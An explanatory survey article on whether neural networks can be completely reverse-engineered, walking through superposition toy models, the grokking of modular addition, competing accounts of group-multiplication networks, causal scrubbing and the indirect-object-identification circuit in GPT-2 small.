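# Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks: whether it can be done and how to measure progress

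## What it would mean to understand a network completely

Complete reverse-engineering of a neural network means using the network's numbers to explain its computation. The explanation must cover all the network's parts and all relevant inputs, and account for all of its performance. Research with this aim is called ambitious interpretability. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms by which trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process rather than the mechanisms themselves. Training produces millions or billions of numbers that do the job, mostly for reasons the developers do not know.

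Researchers disagree about whether anyone can completely understand a large network, and about whether such a distant goal is worth the effort. In December 2025, Leo Gao favored ambitious interpretability, while Neel Nanda favored pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever partial understanding helps with a chosen safety task and is judged by results on that task.

### What a network is made of

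A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words), passes it through a series of layers, and produces another list, such as a probability for each possible next word. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons' outputs on a particular input are called activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

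Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on examples, computes a number for how wrong the outputs were (the loss), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over all the words predicted. With base-two logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit on that word, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits.

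Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each word, a head computes how much information to take from each earlier word. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately.

A researcher can read every weight in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any activation at will, and still not know what method the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this a strange paradox in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

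### The circuits programme of 2020

In *Zoom In*, an essay published on 10 March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the aim of tracing a whole network by hand. They asked what picture would emerge if people spent thousands of hours "tracing through every neuron and its connections". Chris Olah, the first author, had begun trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and had presented the essay's ideas in a talk in 2019. All six authors worked at OpenAI, and they mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on how the term arose. The first explicit definition followed in 2021 and compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

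*Zoom In* made three claims, which its authors labelled speculative. The first was that networks are built out of features. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular mixture of neurons). The second was that weights link features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, for instance, the incoming weights of a car-detecting neuron show that it combines a window detector at the top of its patch of the image with a wheel detector at the bottom. The third was that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks, so that work on one model would carry over to the next. Olah and colleagues admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for this third claim.

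They also reported that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is an obstacle to understanding the network. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight has to serve for 25 possible connections. The car detector showed how such neurons can arise. The next layer has no clean car neuron, and the network spreads the car feature across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

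### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show superposition in full. Take three features, each a number that is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, and only two neurons to hold them. (Strictly these are two plain sums, since the toy applies no ReLU at this point.) The network computes

h = Wx

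where x is the list of three feature values, W is a table of weights with two rows and three columns, and h is the pair of activations. It then estimates the original values as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, and its direction represents one feature. When the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement puts the arrows 120 degrees apart. One such W has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the biases are zero and only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the two neurons hold (1, 0). The dot products of that pair with the three arrows are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which is correct.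 If features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, the dot products are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), half of what it should be. If all three are present with value 1, the arrows cancel, the neurons hold (0, 0), and the information is lost.

So the scheme works well only if features rarely coincide. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. The scheme also depends on the ReLU, because without it the stray −0.5s would stay in the output. Storing more features than there are dimensions never improves a purely linear network.

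Anyone who studied these two neurons one at a time would be puzzled. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two, and the second responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. The network represents the features as directions that match a single neuron only by accident, and in a real network we don't know those directions in advance.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks can also compute in this overlapping form. An absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for the positive side and one for the negative. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute it for 100 features at once, and when the features were rare enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, listing a network's neurons would not list its features. They wanted a full list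 of features because without one, no one could hope to say that a model lacks some kind of circuit.

### The restatement of 2023

By the time *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 24 May 2023) set out the longer-term hopes for this work, the emphasis had moved from tracing every neuron to having a foundation for checking claims. Mathematicians seldom argue from axioms and programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but both can, with effort, work at that level to check a claim. Features and circuits would let researchers check claims about a network in the same way.

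One reason to start at the bottom, according to Olah, is that a search that starts from a hypothesis tends to confirm it. Suppose someone expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector and trains a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to find it. The probe will succeed one layer too early, in a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well.

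The ultimate purpose was safety, and in particular being able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance over a known range of data, but such claims must hold in the worst case and on inputs unlike any seen before. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to enumerate them and so reason about what Olah called "all model behavior". He described the idea as vague and highly speculative, said that it required solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

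### Four ways for an account to be complete

"Complete" can mean several things here, and results that meet one meaning often fail another. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from across the field, separate how much of the network an account covers from how much of the range of tasks it covers. For judging claims of full understanding, two more meanings are worth keeping apart:

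- The account covers every part. Each weight, neuron or feature has a stated role and none is left over. A claim that some mechanism is absent from a network needs this kind of coverage.
- The account covers every relevant input. Watching for one kind of behaviour may require only a narrow slice of inputs, while a formal proof about the model requires all of them.
- The account covers all of the performance. If a model predicts text with a loss of 3 bits per word, and the mechanism in the account would manage only 3.5, then something that matters is still unexplained.
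- The account answers everything that some reader, a person or a machine, could ask.

Curve detection in InceptionV1 shows that an account can do well on performance but less well on parts and coverage of inputs. A family of neurons in an early layer responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues found from the weights that, at every point along the curve, the neuron is excited by a simpler curve detector from an earlier layer that lines up with it, and inhibited by one facing the opposite way. They then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, following that description, and it behaved much like the original, though not exactly. But the trained neurons also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. They also could not fully rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons,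 so the account's coverage of inputs is incomplete too.

The requirement that a reader understand the explanation is the hardest to define. A file of all the network's weights omits no part of it and accounts for its full performance on every input, but a person who reads the file learns almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that what counts as an explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. A machine might be able to use an explanation that has been simplified far less. Olah compared that prospect to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can take in, and he worried about trusting one AI system to confirm that another is safe. It is only a conjecture that people can understand the important parts at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and give it a strong form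 (everything important is humanly understandable) and a weak one (most of it is), but they don't argue that either is true.

### Faithful explanations

An explanation can cover much of a network and still be wrong about it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted a given direction by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

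Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for explanations of a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer also closely match the network's actual activations, over some distribution of data. For example, if a network multiplies two numbers by adding their logarithms, an explanation based on repeated addition would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it would get the intermediate steps wrong.

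Under this definition, the researcher must choose the data D and decide how close counts as "closely". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this consequence, quoting a maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A claim of faithfulness is therefore hard to assess without a stated range of inputs and a stated tolerance.

Much of the research on circuits uses the same words more narrowly. A circuit is called "faithful" if it comes close to the full network's behaviour on one chosen task, which is the behavioural standard. It is "minimal" if it contains no unnecessary parts, and "complete" if nothing outside it matters for that task. A circuit can meet all three criteria while the rest of the network and every other task remain unexplained.

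### The kinds of evidence

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test whether the proposal predicts the network's behaviour. The tests differ mainly in what the researchers do to the network.

Ablation removes part of a network's activity, replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what changes. Using values from another input can be quite precise. For example, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", swaps in activations recorded on "the capital of Italy is", and looks for the swaps that change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This finds the parts that distinguish the two countries, but it misses whatever the two runs have in common, such as the information that the answer should be a city.

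Researchers can also test an explanation by replacing the network's activations entirely with a reconstruction built from it. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the model performs worse with the reconstructed activations, the dictionary doesn't capture everything the model uses.

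Some researchers instead try to shrink the circuits, because a person is more likely to be able to check all of a smaller circuit that still performs the task. They train a language model with nearly all its weights held at zero (a weight-sparse transformer), or split the weights of an ordinary trained model into simple components, few of which are needed for any one input (parameter decomposition).

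The remaining approach is to deduce a network's loss or accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples. The result is called a mechanistic estimate. Researchers can then compare it with the true value, measured by running the network on samples. A gap suggests that their account of the network is incomplete.

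## Small networks that have been called fully understood

The best-known claims of complete understanding concern very small networks trained on mathematical tasks. These tasks are suitable because a researcher knows the correct output for every possible input and can run the network on all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) said that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that small transformers learn for adding numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the weights, favored pragmatic interpretability by 2025. Their description of the algorithm has held up, but other researchers have since had to add to it.

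### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 50 + 80 makes 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

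According to Nanda's team, the network treats each number as a point on a circle. Going up by one number turns the point through a fixed angle

w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number, the frequency. The embedding (the table of weights that turns an input number into activations) supplies the coordinates of the two points, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for input a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for input b. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, using the trigonometric identities

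cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum, 1, exactly when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

For example, if a = 50, b = 80 and k = 14, the first point lies 22/113 of the way round the circle, at coordinates (0.34, 0.94), and the second lies 103/113 of the way round, at (0.85, −0.53). The identities give 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79 for the cosine of the sum and 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62 for its sine. The correct answer, 17, has the same coordinates, (0.79, 0.62), so it scores 0.79² + 0.62², which is 1 apart from rounding. But 25 scores 0.998, so a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the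 wrong ones. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account at several points in the network. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been making the predictions slightly worse.

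The account explains individual neurons less well. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing those 433 activations with their formulas, while leaving the other 79 neurons as they were, raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

### What the progress measures track

These networks soon get every training pair right but do badly on the pairs held back for testing. Then, after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted a measure that would change gradually before the jump, and they built two from their account of the trained network. Both measures start by writing the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

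- Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the constant term and the 20 wave terms that belong to the five key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with the circular algorithm alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so a network that relies on memory should hardly notice the removal.

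For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, as expected of a network that was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means that the network was coming to depend on the circular algorithm. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the algorithm was already in place and the network was removing its memorized answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training and so favors the solution with smaller ones. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

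The "progress measures" here, restricted and excluded loss, track how much a network has learned, not how well researchers understand it. Calculating either one requires knowing the five frequencies, which researchers find by analyzing the trained network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers usually analyze the final mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues noted that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come.

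### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found two different algorithms. The first, which they named the clock, was the method Nanda's team had described, and a standard one-layer transformer used it. The second, which they named the pizza, appeared in a network that differed only in having constant attention, which always gave both inputs the same weight. This network also put the numbers on a circle, but its steps after that were different.

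The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two input points. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2 o'clock. The sum 6 + 10 also makes 4, but its midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line through the center. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, with two facing slices for each answer.

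The two methods give different logits for one frequency:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza method is the distance of the midpoint from the center. If the two inputs lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the center and the method fails. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that inputs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of answers right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

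Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the methods apart. In the constant-attention network, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it describes the wrong algorithm for this network.

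The difference probably depends on which operations are easy for the network. The clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. When Zhong's team blended constant and ordinary attention, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once.

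Many networks did neither. By the researchers' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study. Their experiments deliberately varied the architecture, so the percentages don't describe networks in general. They do show that knowing a network has learned the task isn't enough to tell which algorithm it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for the task.

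### How the neurons add the angles

Nanda and colleagues had shown that cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) could be read from the MLP's activations, but not how a layer of ReLU neurons produces them. Yip and colleagues, in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), pointed out that the MLP had remained a black box in a network that was thought to be understood. They also criticized *The Clock and the Pizza*, which had described the MLP by running it on every possible input. The resulting list is as long as the behavior it describes, and making one would be infeasible for a network with many more possible inputs.

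Yip's team found that the ReLU neurons can be understood as doing numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. A short calculation shows how neurons could add angles this way. Suppose there are N neurons, that neuron i computes ReLU(cos(θ − φᵢ)), and that the angles φᵢ are spread evenly round the circle. Give each neuron an output weight of cos(2φᵢ) and take the average:

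(1/N) Σ ReLU(cos(θ − φᵢ)) cos(2φᵢ) ≈ cos(2θ)/(3π)

With many neurons, the sum approaches an integral whose exact value is the expression on the right, so the layer doubles the angle θ. The pizza's midpoint lies along the angle w(a+b)/2, and doubling that gives w(a+b), the angle needed for the answer. No single neuron computes a quantity worth naming. The result exists only in the sum, which may be why an analysis of the neurons one at a time had missed it.

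### Three accounts of the same permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set, subject to a few conditions. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two group elements.

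One proposed algorithm is meant to cover every finite group. Each element of a group can be represented by a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, to combine elements a and b, the network looks up their matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the product by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries. That sum is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

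Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits and features that networks learn on this task. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest lowered the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They also said that they had completely reverse-engineered the network, but they described a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron helps determine whether the combined shuffle puts one particular object in one particular place. It sorts each of the two shuffles into one of five classes (the cosets of the title) and assigns a number to that class. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the object ends up in that place. For five objects there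 are 25 such questions, and the answers together identify the combined shuffle.

They looked for the matrices that the earlier team had described and found them only in the simplest case, where each matrix is a 1 or a −1 that records whether the shuffle is even or odd. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well. For example, the logits rise and fall with the predicted matrix scores, but so does a count of the classes that two shuffles share.

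Stander and colleagues also tested their own explanation. If a neuron is meant to detect zero, a ReLU works badly because it also turns negative numbers into zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should then help the network, even though it was trained with the ReLU. When they tried this, the average loss fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

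Two teams had each claimed a complete account of the same kind of network, but their accounts disagreed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrix account did not explain the ReLU step, and the coset account fitted many different settings of the weights, including some that would give bad answers.

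Wu's team found a structure that both had missed. For the five-object shuffles, the network learns sets of vectors, and each shuffle only reorders the vectors within a set. The simplest set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A full circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so it needs at least 25 neurons. This explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which the matrix account had left unexplained. The smallest set of vectors for the rarer representation has ten members, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons.

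They then set a harder test by using each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. For 100 newly trained networks, the coset explanation gave a minimum of zero every time. Their own explanation gave a minimum of nearly 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest. On inspection, many of the failures departed from the structure they had described. They therefore claimed to understand only about half of the networks. They were also cautious about the coset result, because a minimum of zero can result from a poor proof as well as a bad explanation.

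Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. They concluded that such interventions, which are among the usual methods for testing explanations, can refute an explanation, but that passing them is weaker support than it seems. Researchers still use these networks. For example, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) takes its task, model and training from the coset study and adds further tasks built from the same groups.

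### A hidden function, automatic extraction and a game

In all of this work, the researchers chose the problem and knew the mathematics behind it. Stephen Casper, a critic of such hand-picked examples, set a challenge to see what would happen on a problem that solvers hadn't chosen. He supplied a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Solvers had to explain the network and find the rule behind the labels, which he kept secret.

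Two researchers spent about 24 working hours on it and produced half of what he had asked for. They found that the network mostly computes two scores for each pair of numbers, each the sum of one value for the first number and one for the second. It outputs 1 if both scores pass their thresholds. To test this, they replaced activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implied that the swap should not matter. The network still gave the right label 94.1% of the time, compared with 98.6% without the swaps.

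But the solvers did not find Casper's rule, and they argued that no one could recover it from the weights. The network had memorized the rough shapes that the labels make when laid out on a grid, and filled in the gaps, instead of learning the rule. The solvers didn't regard this as a failure, because they had set out to learn what the network does. Casper accepted the solution with a caveat. He thought it counted against the hope of extracting new knowledge from trained networks, and he noted that nobody had explained why the errors clustered near the curved edges of the shapes. For complete reverse-engineering, the solvers have the stronger argument, because a faithful account of a network that has memorized its answers has to describe the memorization.

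Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate reverse-engineering in *Opening the AI black box*. Their program, MIPS, trains a recurrent network (one that reads a list item by item, updating an internal state) and converts it into Python code. On tasks with whole numbers or bits, the internal states tend to fall into separate clusters. A network that adds binary numbers, for instance, has four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. MIPS labels the clusters, rewrites the network as a lookup table, and searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

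MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples and never saw the networks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. For those 32 tasks the code can replace the network, which is about as strict a standard as anyone could ask on the chosen task. But the conditions were favorable, because Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could do each task and dropped any task on which training fell short of perfect accuracy.

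Of these studies, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the most ambitious network and makes the most modest claim, which is to "partially reverse-engineer" it. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Nobody programmed the network to plan ahead, but it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

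The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the puzzle. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold a plan. A high activation on a square in one of these channels means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a certain direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet an obstacle or each other. Where two directions compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

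To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also changed the activations that represent moves, and in 88% of attempts this made the network choose a different move from the one it was about to make. But 21 channels have no label. Their activations sometimes matter, apparently more on hard puzzles, and the researchers say they understand very little about these channels.

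### What "fully" left out

The three teams that claimed complete accounts of arithmetic or permutation networks could check every possible input, and their accounts explained most of what the networks did. Each team identified a quantity in the network and showed that it mattered, but when others later asked how the neurons jointly produce that quantity, they found no answer in the published account. The word "fully" was fair for the algorithm at one level of detail, but not for the 512 ReLUs that implement it.

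Claims of full understanding also covered fewer networks than readers might have assumed. Changing the attention layer was enough to make a network learn the pizza algorithm instead of the clock algorithm, and Wu's team found networks that their explanation did not fit after changing only the random starting weights. A full account of one trained network therefore has to be checked again on the next one, even if the task and the architecture are the same.

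Stander and colleagues noted that they had a small network, access to every input, and a task that mathematicians had already studied thoroughly. Researchers who study language models have none of these advantages. Even with all three, Stander and colleagues found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions, and a year later a third team showed that their account was incomplete.

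## Testing a circuit by removing and swapping parts

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit in a language model by changing part of the model's activity while it processes a text and checking whether the output changes as their account predicts.

A circuit is necessary for a behavior if removing the circuit destroys the behavior. It is sufficient if removing everything else leaves the behavior intact. A circuit can have one property without the other. For example, if two separate circuits do the same job and the network can use either result, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

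### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The result of an ablation depends on what researchers substitute for the activity they remove. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose the output of one attention head carries both the information that the next word is a name and the information that the name is Mary.

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which removes both pieces. It can also disturb later layers that rely on the head's average output as a constant.
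- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of texts. If all those texts call for a name, the average still indicates a name but no longer indicates which one.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on another text, chosen at random. If that text also calls for a name, this too removes only the information about which name.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well with the part deleted. Zero and mean ablation can also give later layers a value that they never normally receive. For example, if a head always outputs either −1 or 1 and its mean is 0, mean ablation replaces its output with a value the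 head never produces. Resampling avoids this problem because it only uses values that the part actually produces.

### Loss recovered

Researchers often summarize a test of sufficiency as loss recovered, the share of the damage done by ablation that is undone when the explained parts are put back:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − circuit loss) / (ablated loss − full loss)

The full loss is the intact model's loss. The circuit loss is the loss when only the explained parts work normally, and the ablated loss is the loss when those parts are removed too. In a made-up example, if the ablated loss is 5.0, the circuit loss 3.2 and the full loss 3.0, the circuit recovers (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90%.

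The result depends heavily on the ablated loss. If a harsher ablation had raised that loss to 10.0, the same circuit, with a loss of 3.2, would have recovered 97%. A milder ablation that raised it only to 4.0 would have given 80%. The figure can also fall below zero, or exceed 100% if the circuit alone does better than the whole model.

### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests which parts of a network matter, while causal scrubbing also tests whether each part represents what the researcher thinks it does. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. The diagram then determines which activations should be interchangeable.

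Redwood Research's example is a network that reads three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test on the input (5, 6, 7) then goes as follows:

1. Start at the output. D should represent only "yes, at least one is greater than 3", so any other input with the same answer may stand in for the original. Suppose the program picks (8, 0, 4).
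2. Move back to the parts that feed D. For A, pick any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick any input whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 5). For C, pick any input at all.
3. Move back again. A should use only the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A can come from yet another input. Do the same for B.
4. Run the network on this mixture and record the loss against the right answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat with many inputs and average.

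If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the loss. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

The first results came from two small transformers. One had learned to tell whether a string of brackets balances. Redwood Research believed that two of its heads checked that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, while a third checked that no bracket closes before it opens. When the researchers added an account of how the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. It recovered 84% when they instead added an account of the third head's inputs, and 72% when they added both.

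That 72% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers set the zero point of the scale by shuffling the right answers at random, which gives a very confident model a high loss of 4.30. The scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of only 0.57.

The other network was a two-layer language model without MLPs, and the behavior was induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. The model reads "Dursley" as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared, the model should predict "ley" after the next "urs". On the standard account, a head in the first layer labels each piece with the piece before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the piece labelled "urs" and copies it.

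A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, reports the tests step by step. The model's loss was 0.160 on text chosen so that induction would often help, which counted as 100%, and 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text, which counted as 0%. The standard account recovered 35% of this 0.053 difference. The part about what the head copies recovered 90% by itself, but the part about what it searches for recovered only 51%.

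The researchers then loosened the account by letting the induction heads use the average effect of all the first-layer heads, which raised the score to 62%. Letting the induction heads match up to three pieces of text instead of one raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads look for earlier copies of the current piece. When the researchers exempted these heads, and the one that labels pieces, from scrubbing, the score reached 91%, but the account became less specific. A more specific version, in which the copy-seeking heads act as if they looked only at the current piece, scored 86%.

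So the well-known account of induction was roughly right about what the head copies but incomplete about how the head finds it. Even the researchers who produced the 35% score were unsure how bad it was. One of them later commented that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the post and possibly the same researcher, wrote that few people had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. The method has had more success on toy networks. One researcher reported that the published account of modular addition held up quite well, and the solvers of Casper's challenge used tests of this kind.

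### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from research on the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes such sentences. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word names the person who receives something.

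The logit difference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across sentences generated from 15 templates, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped in its activity on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later parts, and looked for swaps that reduced the logit difference. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a simple procedure:

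1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and pass on the position of the first "John". Duplicate token heads do this directly, and induction heads do it with the help of previous token heads.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads look at the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

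The other two classes don't fit the procedure as neatly. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying if the usual name movers fail.

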